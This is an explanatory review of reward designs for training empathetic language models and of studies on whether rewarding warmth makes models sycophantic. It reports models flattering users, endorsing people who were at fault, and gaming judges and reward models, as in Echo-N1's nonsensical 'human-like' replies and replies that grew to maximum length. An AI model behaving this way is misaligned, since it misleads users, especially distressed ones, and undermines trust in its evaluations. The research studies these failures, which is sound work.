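Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2021) scored the wording of replies in *Towards Facilitating Empathic Conversations in Online Mental Health Support*. Their system, PARTNER, edits replies that volunteers write to people in distress. It learned from conversations on TalkLife, a large peer-support website. In the researchers' example, someone with bipolar disorder writes that they can't cope, and a volunteer tells them to relax and asks whether they have anyone to talk to. A good rewrite keeps that advice and question, but first acknowledges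 that mania is frightening and adds that the volunteer is sorry to hear about the trouble.

PARTNER's reward for empathy came from a classifier that predicts scores on the EPITOME scale for expressed empathy and is right about 80% of the time. With no other reward, PARTNER could have added "That must have been really hard for you" to every reply, so the researchers also rewarded fluency, relevance to the particular post, and variety. PARTNER improved empathy by over 35% more than rival methods did, and experts in clinical psychology preferred its rewrites. PARTNER assisted volunteers, whereas most later systems talk directly to the person in distress.

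In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI worked on the narrower problem of how a model should refuse. They wanted the model to decline requests for self-harm methods, but also to apologize and acknowledge how the user feels. Some human raters had rewarded the wrong things, such as replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

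The researchers broke their description of a good refusal into statements that are either true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology" or that the reply uses judgmental language. A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

R = R_rm + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

where R_rm is the score from an ordinary reward model, each φ is mostly one of these probabilities, and each w is a weight. If judgmental language has a weight of −2, for example, and the grader is 90% sure that a reply is judgmental, the reply loses 1.8 points. An algorithm fits the weights to sets of example replies, so that a perfect refusal scores above a judgmental one and both score above a reply that supplies the harmful information.

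Language models handle narrow questions better than broad ones, but accuracy depends heavily on the size of the grader. The largest grader in the study judged 93.6% of the statements correctly and the smallest 43.8%. The finished model scored 97.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback. This score reflects whether the model refuses and complies when it should, not whether its apology makes a person in distress feel better. A model could also satisfy the statement about acknowledging feelings by using nearly the same sentence every time.

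### A simulated user's mood

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Tencent score the user's reaction to a reply instead of the reply's wording. Asking real people for their reactions throughout training would be slow and expensive, so the researchers had a language model play the user.

1. DeepSeek-V3, the model that plays the user, receives a character with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention, such as wanting sincere praise. It must not reveal the intention.
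2. The model in training replies to the character's opening message.
3. DeepSeek-V3 works out what the reply was meant to convey, whether it suits the hidden intention, and how the character would feel about it. It then raises or lowers the character's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, by up to 10 points.
4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the character's next message in a matching mood, and the cycle repeats.
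5. The conversation ends when the emotion score reaches the top or bottom of the scale, or after a set number of turns. The reward is the final emotion score divided by 100.

Suppose a character's score starts at 50 and four replies change it by −5, +8, +10 and +7. It ends at 70, so the reward is 0.7. The model can recover from a clumsy first reply if its later replies raise the score enough.

The researchers used 500 of these scenarios to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They tested it on the Sentient Benchmark, which uses simulated users of the same kind in 100 new scenarios. They also tested it on ordinary chat with simulated users.

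| Model | Emotional support | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| Trained to reply directly | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Trained to write out its reasoning first | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |

In the best version, the share of support conversations that ended with an emotion score below 10 fell from 76% to 9%, while the share for ordinary chats fell only from 58% to 30%. The trained model nearly matched Gemini, a much larger model, at emotional support but stayed far behind it in chat. Training had little effect on its mathematics and coding.

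Wang and colleagues call these rewards "verifiable", like those for mathematics and code. DeepSeek-V3 writes out the reasons for each change in the emotion score, so people can read them, but there is no known solution to check the score against. The researchers cite earlier work in which the score correlated strongly with ratings of empathy and with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships, which suggests that it isn't arbitrary. But that work used the simulated user only to test models, and the correlation may not hold once models are trained to raise the score.

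The instructions to DeepSeek-V3 define the character's emotion as how much the character enjoys the conversation and is engaged in it. A character who has lost his job could therefore reach an emotion score of 100 without getting any closer to finding a new one.

The characters have eight kinds of hidden intention. Of the 500 training scenarios, 66 feature someone who wants to hear that they are not at fault and 57 feature someone who wants praise for what they did, together almost a quarter. Constant flattery wouldn't earn the highest reward, because another 132 characters want either help reflecting on their own behavior or a critical analysis of what went wrong. The model has to guess what each character wants. But the score depends on what the character wants to hear, regardless of the facts. If a man has shouted at his sister and wants someone to agree that it was her fault, agreeing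 with him should raise his emotion score, and mentioning the shouting should lower it.

During training, the model came to use what the researchers call "deep empathy" more than eight times as often and praised users more, while advice stayed rare. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), its conversational style moved from well below zero to about 4. Wang and colleagues describe advice and problem analysis as low-effort shortcuts that the reward discourages. That description seems harsh, since 58 of the training characters wanted advice. In the best version, though, the average effect of advice on the emotion score rose from −4 to above zero, so the model apparently learned to give advice when people were ready for it.

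The researchers also tried a simulated user who was harder to please. The original user responded favorably to 52.4% of a sample of supportive replies, sometimes just because they were encouraging. The harder user accepted 33.1% and said less about its feelings. The model trained with the original user scored 79.2 with that user and 59.6 with the harder one. The model trained with the harder user did worse, scoring 66.4 and 44.7, probably because a weak model rarely pleased that user and so had few successes to learn from. The drop from 79.2 to 59.6 shows how much the main result depends on how easily the simulated user cheers up.

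### Understanding, expression and reception

*PERM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewards like PARTNER's and RLVER's each assess only one side of the conversation, so that rewarding wording encourages stock phrases and rewarding the user's reaction encourages whatever pleases the user. Its alternative follows the psychologist Godfrey Barrett-Lennard's 1981 account of empathy as a cycle, in which one person understands what another is going through and expresses that understanding, and the other person then feels understood.

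The model being trained first writes an analysis of the user's situation, then a reply. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, gives three scores from 1 to 5, which the researchers rescale to between 0 and 1.

- Resonation: does the analysis identify what the user feels, why they feel it, and what they need but haven't asked for?
- Expression: does the reply sound natural and suit this particular user?
- Reception: how would the user take the reply? The judge imagines being the user and marks down anything cold or intrusive.

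PERM combines the scores with a harmonic mean:

r_emp = 3 / (1/r_res + 1/r_exp + 1/r_rec)

Suppose a reply scores 0.75 for resonation, 0.75 for expression and 0.25 for reception. The plain average is 0.58, but the harmonic mean is 3 / (1.33 + 1.33 + 4) = 0.45, because the low score pulls it down. The model also gains more by improving its lowest score. Raising reception from 0.25 to 0.5 lifts the harmonic mean to 0.64, while raising expression by the same amount, from 0.75 to 1, lifts it only to 0.47. A plain average would reward both improvements equally, so a model could make up for misunderstanding people by expressing itself well.

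PERM also scores the reply from the viewpoint of an imagined bystander, who judges its usefulness, clarity, concision, objectivity and accuracy and ignores how caring it sounds. PERM subtracts 1 from this score and multiplies the result by 0.5, so the bystander's score can lower the reward but not raise it. If the bystander gives the reply above 0.8, the penalty is 0.5 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.1, and the reward falls from 0.45 to 0.35. PERM also applies a small penalty to very long replies.

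Wang and colleagues intend the bystander to discourage flattery, although their instructions to the judge mention padding and exaggeration but not flattery. Flattery can still raise the total reward despite the penalty. If a flattering reply raises reception from 0.25 to 0.75, the harmonic mean rises from 0.45 to 0.75. The bystander's score would have to fall by 0.6, for example from 0.8 to 0.2, to cancel that gain of 0.3. When Shi and colleagues repeated PERM's training with a different judge, the model became more empathetic but no less sycophantic.

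The criteria for reception contain another value judgment. A reply scores 4 out of 5 if it meets the user's hidden need and gives them something useful to do. The judge's instructions give the example of a user who says thanks and leaves to try the suggestion. To score 5, the reply must also leave the user "Grateful and Eager to Continue" and perhaps willing to come back. A reply that helps someone enough for them to end the conversation can therefore score lower than one that keeps them talking.

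### How well PERM worked

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 short scenarios and spent less than $30 on judging. The model's overall score on EQ-Bench3, a test in which language models grade responses to difficult social situations, rose from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. The same model trained with a general-purpose reward model scored 62.3. Among the individual qualities tested, warmth improved the most, from 10.4 to 12.7 out of 20.

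The researchers then removed one part of the reward at a time.

| Reward | Warmth | Practical emotional intelligence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PERM | 12.7 | 13.4 | 66.6 |
| Without resonation | 11.8 | 12.6 | 62.3 |
| Without expression | 12.1 | 13.6 | 66.2 |
| Without reception | 11.7 | 13.2 | 65.6 |
| Without the bystander | 13.1 | 12.5 | 64.9 |

The reward for the analysis mattered most. Removing it eliminated two-thirds of the overall improvement, even though users of the finished model care about the reply and not the analysis. The reward for expression hardly affected the overall score. Without the bystander, the model sounded warmer but got worse at balancing emotional support with practical help, and the researchers describe its replies as fawning.

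The choice of starting model mattered more than any part of the reward. Qwen3-4B, a newer and smaller model, scored 83.1 before any empathy training and 85.7 after PERM. Ordinary improvements in language models had already given it much of what the older model learned from PERM.

Sixty-eight people also compared pairs of replies. They judged PERM's replies more empathetic than the untrained model's 62.5% of the time on everyday conversations and 68.8% of the time on EQ-Bench3 scenarios. When the other reply came from the model trained with the general-purpose reward model, they chose PERM's as more empathetic 66.7% of the time on EQ-Bench3. On everyday conversations they chose it exactly 50% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so they showed no overall preference for the model trained specifically for empathy. When asked which everyday reply handled the situation better,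 however, they preferred PERM's 61.1% of the time.

One of the researchers' examples shows a risk in rewarding a model for finding hidden needs. Emily, a mother at home, writes that her baby is asleep and the house is peaceful and quiet. The untrained model replies that this is wonderful and asks about her plans. The PERM model calls such moments "deeply peaceful and a little bittersweet", suggests lighting a candle or reading a book, and tells her that she deserves this peace. The researchers prefer this reply because they think Emily must be exhausted, and they write an imaginary complaint from her about the first one. She may well be exhausted, since the scenario describes the quiet as rare, but she doesn't say so. Rewarding a model for detecting unspoken sadness could train it to find sadness in people who are simply having a nice afternoon.

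### Rewards that are either 0 or 1

PERM and RLVER both use graded scores. Two systems from 2025 reduce each part of the reward to a yes or a no.

Empathy-R1, by Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, replies to long posts on Chinese counseling websites. Before answering, the model writes an analysis in four parts, covering the person's emotions and situation, the causes and beliefs behind them, what the person wants from the reply, and how to respond. It learned this format from 200 examples that a psychology professional had checked. Its reward is then

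r = r_format + r_answer

The format reward is 1 if all four parts and an answer are present, and 0 otherwise. A program checks this by matching patterns in the text, so a foolish analysis with the right labels scores as well as a perceptive one. For the answer reward, a separate model turns the question and the answer into lists of numbers, and the reward is 1 if the two lists are similar enough. Yao and colleagues trained that model to produce similar lists for a question and a counselor's answer to it, and less similar lists when the answer is a stock phrase, has the wrong emotion or addresses another question.

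Despite the name, the reward contains no explicit measure of empathy. It favors answers that fit a question the way a counselor's would, which is a reasonable proxy for a reply's relevance but a looser one for its kindness. Even so, when twenty members of the public ranked six models' replies to 100 posts, Empathy-R1 came first 44.3% of the time, compared with 16.3% for the next model. Opinions appear to have been divided, since Empathy-R1 came second only 12% of the time, and when it missed the top two, its average position was between fourth and fifth. Yao and colleagues tested the separate contributions of the reward and the four-part analysis only with automatic measures such as word overlap, so it isn't clear which of them people were responding to.

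Echo-N1, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, is a 32-billion-parameter model designed as a companion. Its total reward is

R = R_empathy + R_humanlike

For the empathy part of Echo-N1's reward, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a mediocre reply to each conversation, one that it would rate 3 out of 5. A judge model infers from the conversation what sort of person the user is and what they need at that moment. This part of the reward is 1 if the judge rates Echo-N1's reply as a better fit for the user than the mediocre one. The other part is 1 if a different judge model classifies the reply as human-written.

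Zhang and colleagues first used leading general-purpose models to judge whether a reply sounded human. The reward kept rising while Echo-N1's replies became stranger, because the judges were about as good as guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%. They then trained their own judge, which was right 91% of the time but was given only the reply, without the conversation around it. With that judge, Echo-N1 learned to write natural sentences that made no sense as replies. A version that also received the conversation fixed this and was almost as accurate on the ordinary test, but it recognized only 31% of the strange replies that had fooled the earlier judges.

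As in Lamparth and colleagues' experiments, testing on a fixed set of replies did not reveal a problem with the empathy reward. A conventional reward model picked the better of two replies 98% of the time on such a test, compared with 93% for the researchers' own judge. But when they trained Echo-N1 on the conventional model's scores, its replies grew to the maximum length within a few steps, because the better replies in the reward model's training data had usually been longer. Comparing each reply with a reference delayed this growth, as did replacing graded scores with 0 or 1. Using the researchers' own judge avoided the problem in that experiment.

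In the final test of Echo-N1, a model trained with an empathy reward, simulated users brought it 30 difficult situations in conversations of 12 to 45 turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether each reply helped the user see things differently, feel emotionally supported, and act. Echo-N1 succeeded in 14 cases, the model it started from in none, and Gemini itself in nearly all. The researchers found that Echo-N1 made progress mainly by helping users see their situation differently. It was weakest at emotional support, which most people would call empathy, and its running total on that measure stayed below zero in most conversations.

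Echo-N1's second reward trains the model to write as if a person were answering. This is questionable even when it works, because many people in Penn State's research on empathy preferred to receive empathy from a human, so it matters to them who is replying.

### Criteria that change during the conversation

All of these systems use the same criteria for a user's first message as for the tenth, but a woman who has just lost her job may need sympathy at first and help with an appeal twenty minutes later. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2026) have a language model write a new rubric at every turn. The rubric covers understanding, emotional support and proactive help, with detailed criteria and weights that depend on the state of the conversation. For the woman, emotional support might start with a weight of 0.6 and proactive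 help with 0.1, and the two weights might later swap. The rubric-writing model learned from example rubrics and human preferences.

*From Empathy to Personalized Empathy* (2026) adapts the criteria to each user's emotional needs and preferences, and keeps PERM's bystander penalty. This should prevent some crude mistakes, such as rewarding sympathy when someone has asked three times for a phone number. But the model that writes the rubric also chooses the weights. If it gives comfort too much weight relative to truth for a particular user, the reward will train the other model to do the same.

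### What these rewards have in common

The table compares the systems that talk or write to people in distress.

| System | What earns the reward | What scores it in training | Who or what scored the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | Expressed empathy, fluency, relevance and variety | For empathy, a classifier trained on people's ratings | Automatic measures and clinical psychology experts |
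| RLVER | A simulated user's final mood | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| PERM | Understanding, expression and reception, minus a penalty | GPT-4o-mini | Language models and 68 people |
| Empathy-R1 | The right format and a relevant answer | A pattern check and a model trained on counselors' answers | Word overlap with human answers, and 20 people |
| Echo-N1 | Beating a mediocre reply and sounding human | Two language models | Mainly Gemini 2.5 Pro |

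Of the five elements of compassion that Strauss and colleagues list, these rewards cover noticing suffering best. PERM scores it directly, and RLVER's model can please a character only by noticing what they are hiding. The rewards score feeling moved only as far as the reply expresses it. None of them measures whether the model treats different sufferers alike, and none directly scores bearing discomfort, although RLVER gives its model a reason to stay patient with someone in a bad mood.

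These rewards account for acting to relieve suffering only by estimating how someone would react to the text. PERM's training covers a single reply and RLVER's a single conversation, and the person whose relief counts is imaginary in both. *EmoLLM* (2026), which reviews this kind of work, also finds that most of the reward signals are rules of thumb or apply to one reply at a time. The rewards leave out people outside the conversation, so the sister of the man who shouted has no effect on the score.

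Language models also do much of the judging. In RLVER, the same model plays the user, sets the reward and scores the test, so any error in its judgments of what comforts people will raise both the training reward and the test result. Echo-N1 reduced this problem by hiding the scoring criteria from the model that played the user. But Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the replies that Echo-N1 had to beat in training, judged the final test, and came first in it.

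Wang and colleagues, who developed PERM, tested the finished RLVER model on EQ-Bench3, which uses a different judge. Training had raised the model's score with RLVER's own simulated users from 13.3 to 79.2, but its EQ-Bench3 score only from 60.1 to 61.8. The two scales aren't comparable point for point, and a rival team did the testing, but the difference between the two gains is large enough to suggest that the model learned a good deal about how to get high scores from DeepSeek-V3 in particular.

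Human judges are a better check, and three of the five systems had them. Experts read PARTNER's rewrites, 68 people compared PERM's replies, and 20 ranked Empathy-R1's, but they were all judging replies to someone else's problem.

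## Does rewarding warmth make models less truthful?

ChatGPT users can rate the replies they receive thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025, its developer, OpenAI, added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is sycophancy, agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of the truth or their own interests.

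OpenAI's reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe and whether users like it. The company believes that the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that users' ratings probably made the problem worse, because they sometimes favor agreeable replies.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.3 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of w and the ratings have the remaining 1 − w, the honest reply scores higher when

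w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.6w + 0.9(1 − w)

which requires w to be above 0.6. At 0.7, training favors honesty. At 0.5 it favors flattery, although the main signal still ranks the honest reply higher.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves more generally that training on human preferences increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highest-scoring replies. For example, if 30% of a model's replies to a false claim agree with it, but 50% of its highest-scoring replies do, training will raise the share that agree above 30%.

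OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and added newer data, and OpenAI did not report an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward. The episode is therefore good evidence that a change in training can make a widely used model sycophantic, but weaker evidence that the ratings were the main cause. It is even weaker evidence about warmth, since people click thumbs-up for many reasons.

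OpenAI's tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model liked it. Their approval couldn't reveal sycophancy, though, because a sycophantic model has learned to win approval. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went ahead with the release.

### Training models to sound warm

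Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested the effect of warmth more directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite every ChatGPT reply in 1,617 real conversations with people to sound warmer without changing its content. They then trained five models, ranging in size from Llama-8b (8 billion parameters) to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewritten replies. This is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to copy examples rather than to maximize a reward.

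The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and requests to promote conspiracy theories. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The warm models made more mistakes on every test, with increases of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract puts the increase at 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average.)

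Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence about the user's feelings, their relationship with the model or how much was at stake. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and shrank to 5.2 points when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no significant difference.

The warm models also affirmed users' false beliefs more often. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that they think it is London. The warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' when the question contained no false belief or emotion, 11 points higher when users stated a false belief, and 12.1 points higher when they also expressed an emotion.

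Some simpler explanations don't account for the gap. Warm replies were shorter, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Four of the five models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, though Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on one of them. The models also refused harmful requests at about the same rate as before.

The most important comparison was with "cold" training, in which the researchers trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten to be direct, concise and unemotional. Across models and conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. So training on these conversations doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate.

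However, the cold models don't show what would have happened with no change of tone. Suppose that training on these conversations lowers accuracy by 5 points in any style, that a cold style raises it by 5, and that a warm style lowers it by another 2. The cold model would match the original and the warm model would lose 7 points, only 2 of them because of warmth. The researchers also trained the cold version of GPT-4o with a lower learning rate than the warm one, which means smaller adjustments, because its training was less stable. They used identical settings for the warm and cold versions of the other two models.

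### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi and colleagues ran the missing comparison in October 2026. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained three models, each with about 8 billion parameters, on three versions of it. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another used warm rewrites. The third used "adaptive" rewrites, which were direct for facts and code, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medical or legal matters, and warm for personal troubles.

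Shi and colleagues drew four of their eleven tests from the question sets that Ibrahim and colleagues used. Shi and colleagues scored one of these, the requests to promote conspiracy theories, for honesty instead of accuracy. For the other three tests, the table shows how far accuracy fell from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

| Test | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Adaptive rewrites |
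|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 7.0 | 5.7 | 5.0 |
| General knowledge | 7.0 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Medical questions | 5.0 | 5.3 | 4.3 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the damage to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training material and the tests. The training conversations often have many turns, whereas most of the tests use single factual or reasoning questions, and a model that adapts to long conversations can get worse at answering single questions.

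The results vary a lot around the averages. On general knowledge, warm rewrites lowered accuracy by 4 points more than the original replies did for Llama and Qwen, but by 9 points less for the DeepSeek model. These differences vary too much to safely conclude that warmth has no effect of its own on accuracy.

Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test couldn't have detected much of an increase. It measures how often a model picks the answer that matches the user's stated opinion on questions about philosophy, politics and research, and the three models already did so at least 93% of the time before any training. Agreeing with someone's politics is also different from telling them something false, such as that London is the capital of France.

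### What the two experiments can show

| | Ibrahim and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,617 | 15,870 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Models | Five, from 8 billion parameters to GPT-4o | Three, with about 8 billion parameters each |
| Control | Cold rewrites, for three larger models | Original replies, for all three models |
| Sad users with false beliefs | Tested | Not tested with this control |

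Ibrahim and colleagues can conclude that warm training leads to more errors than cold training on the same conversations. Because they didn't train a model on the unchanged replies, they can't tell how much of the 7.4 points comes from warmth. Shi and colleagues' results show that a fall in accuracy after warm training isn't enough evidence that warmth caused it, but not that unchanged replies would have caused similar damage in the earlier experiment. Shi and colleagues trained their models on about five times as many conversations in total and used twice the learning rate for the openly available ones. Both differences probably increase forgetting. Small models may also forget more easily, as Llama-8b's loss on the standard test suggests.

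The effect of users' sadness is the strongest evidence that forgetting is not the whole explanation. A model that had only become worse at geography should do about equally badly whether the user is sad or happy. Ibrahim and colleagues found a much larger gap when users expressed sadness and no significant change when they expressed happiness, as one would expect if warm models avoid contradicting people who seem vulnerable. Settling the question would require training larger models on original, warm and cold replies, then testing all of them with sad users who hold false beliefs.

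These experiments trained models to copy warm replies. Reinforcement learning could have different effects, because the model generates its own replies and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. Shi and colleagues ran one preliminary experiment of this kind, training Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 prompts with the PERM reward, which combines scores for understanding, expression and likely reception. The model's score for empathy in mental health counseling rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, but its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 35% to 29% and its belief honesty from 26% to 20%. Its scores in mathematics and on the test of common misconceptions did not change.

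Belief honesty measures whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. For example, a model may say that people landed on the moon when asked directly, but write a persuasive article calling the landing a hoax when a user demands one. The test has only 125 items, so a fall of 6 points represents about eight answers and could be due to chance. The fall in general knowledge, about 30 answers out of 500, is harder to attribute to chance. But the researchers did only one training run on one model and did not train a comparison model with a reward unrelated to empathy, so the fall might be a side effect of reinforcement learning on this kind of conversation. The reward includes a score for accuracy, but the judge assigns it without checking a reference answer.

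### Validation-seekers and everyone else

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a better control for studying rewards. The study trained Qwen2.5-7B with RLVER, in which the reward is a simulated user's final mood, and varied only the share of users who secretly wanted validation. That share is 24.6% in RLVER's own set of characters, and the study also tested 0%, 12% and 50%.

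They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. A reply counted as an endorsement if it told the poster they weren't in the wrong and named no fault of theirs. Two language models from different families labeled the replies, and each matched the human labels in at least 96% of the cases where two annotators agreed. A warm reply that also named the poster's fault rarely counted as an endorsement, so the measure doesn't just track warmth.

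The original model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. Training without validation-seekers left the rate at 34% to 36%. Including them raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points for every 10-point increase in their share. The increase varied between repeated runs, and one run with 24.6% validation-seekers produced a larger increase than one with 50%, but the trend was clear across the ten runs.

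This result is hard to explain as forgetting, since every model went through the same kind of training and only the mix of users differed. Models trained with more validation-seekers did move further from the original model, but the share of validation-seekers still made a difference when Zhang and colleagues compared models that had moved equally far. No Qwen model trained without validation-seekers changed by more than 3 points at any stage.

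### A lower bar for everyone

The model endorsed all users more readily, rather than only those who wanted validation, because it couldn't reliably distinguish them from users with whom it should have stayed candid. Predictions of whether someone wanted validation, based on their opening messages, were right only 63% of the time, on a measure where chance is 50%.

A simple model with invented numbers shows why this lowers the bar for everyone. Suppose a validation-seeker's mood rises by 2 points after an endorsement, whoever is at fault. Other users gain 4 points from an endorsement if they are blameless and lose 4 if they are at fault, because they wanted the truth. If the share of validation-seekers is s and the model puts the chance that a user is at fault at p, an endorsement is worth on average

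2s + (1 − s)(4 − 8p)

With no validation-seekers, this is positive when p is below 50%, so the model should endorse people who are probably blameless. The limit rises to 58% with 25% validation-seekers and to 75% with 50%. The model's estimate of who is at fault stays the same, but it needs stronger evidence of fault before it withholds an endorsement.

Zhang and colleagues checked for this pattern with signal-detection theory, a standard way to separate how well a judge tells two groups apart from how readily the judge says yes. If H is the share of blameless posters the model endorses and F is the share of at-fault posters it endorses, then

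d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a lower bar. The original model endorsed 61% of blameless posters and 34% of those at fault, which gives a d′ of about 0.69 and a c of about 0.07.

Raising the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowered c, the model's threshold for endorsing a poster, by 0.46 according to one judge and 0.69 according to the other. By the first judge's figures, the model would endorse about 79% of blameless posters and about half of those at fault. Its ability to tell the two groups apart, measured by d′, did not fall.

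Asking for honesty barely helped. In one condition, the researchers added a request such as "Please be honest with me: if I'm in the wrong here, tell me directly". In the runs with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11.1 points with this request and 12.7 points without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Such requests had little effect on the original model either, and the training gave it no incentive to heed them. During training, endorsement of users who wanted to reflect on their behavior or analyze what had happened also rose, from 71% to 92%. The model seldom challenged these users, so it rarely received the higher reward that a challenge would have earned.

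### Replacing the emotion reward

The effect shrank but didn't disappear when Zhang and colleagues replaced the emotion score, which directly measures how pleased the user is, with a rating from 1 to 10 for the whole conversation. The language model that gave this rating saw neither the user's hidden goal nor the emotion score, and its instructions didn't mention agreement. For at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% and 0% validation-seekers was 13.1 points, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion reward.

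The likely reason is that the rating model could still read the user's replies. If a validation-seeker writes "finally, someone understands", the conversation looks like a success, and if she argues and leaves, it looks like a failure. The new rating correlated with the emotion score at 0.76. It didn't raise endorsement when there were no validation-seekers, so the bias came from the users' reactions, not from the rating model itself. Replacing a mood score with a "quality" score won't help much if the rating model infers quality from the user's mood.

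The researchers also tried telling the model each user's goal during training. It then learned to endorse users seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became more critical of most other users. This protects people who want the truth, but those seeking validation no longer get an honest verdict. In practice, most users don't state such a goal.

Existing tests mostly failed to detect the change. The trained Qwen models' scores on one sycophancy test changed by no more than about 4 points, and scores on EQ-Bench3 showed no pattern. Zhang and colleagues also examined models that other teams had released after empathy training. Five of the six usable ones were more likely than their original versions to endorse at-fault posters who had asked for honesty. For Kardia-R1, the rate rose from 30% to 64%. These models differ from their originals in several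 ways, so the comparison can't identify the cause. The researchers had also predicted that two particular models would show the effect, but only one clearly did.

All the users in training were simulated, and nobody knows what share of real users want validation or how strongly they would reward it. The verdicts came from Reddit readers who had heard only one side of the story. A smaller experiment with a Llama model found a similar effect, but one of its runs without validation-seekers also showed a 6-point rise. The larger experiment is still the clearest evidence so far that rewarding a model for pleasing people can make it less candid, because its comparison isolates the cause well.

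### Why removing one bias can strengthen another

Subtracting points for agreement can leave other biases in place, because reward models usually favor several superficial qualities at once. Suppose a reward model gives a plain correction 1 point, a correction with added praise 2 points and outright agreement 3. If the developer subtracts 3 points for agreement, the correction with added praise still scores higher than the plain one.

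Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. In one example, their length penalty made a small model overconfident. Hedging takes extra words, so a penalty for length discourages it. At its strongest, the penalty cut the average reply from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%.

Many corrections have roughly this form:

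R′ = R − gφ

where R is the original reward, φ is the unwanted feature, such as length, and g is how strongly the reward depends on it. Developers estimate g on a fixed set of replies, so the corrected reward passes a check on those replies almost by definition. Training then produces different replies, on which the relationship between length, confidence and quality may not be the same. Lamparth and colleagues retested one published correction that had cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 on a common set of prompts. When they compared replies to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models now favored shorter ones, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the old one.

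They also prove that no score based only on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from substitution or from overcorrection, where quality falls without another bias taking over. The proof keeps the rewards and the test replies the same and shows that changing only the starting model can produce each of these outcomes. The result holds even if the test includes the true quality of every reply, which no real test does. They therefore recommend testing what the model writes after training.

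Sycophancy is also linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posters who were at fault, and found that replies endorsing the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. Pointing out a fault tactfully probably takes more words than saying "you did nothing wrong", so penalizing length might encourage endorsement. In their training experiment, however, the length penalty had no significant effect on sycophancy.

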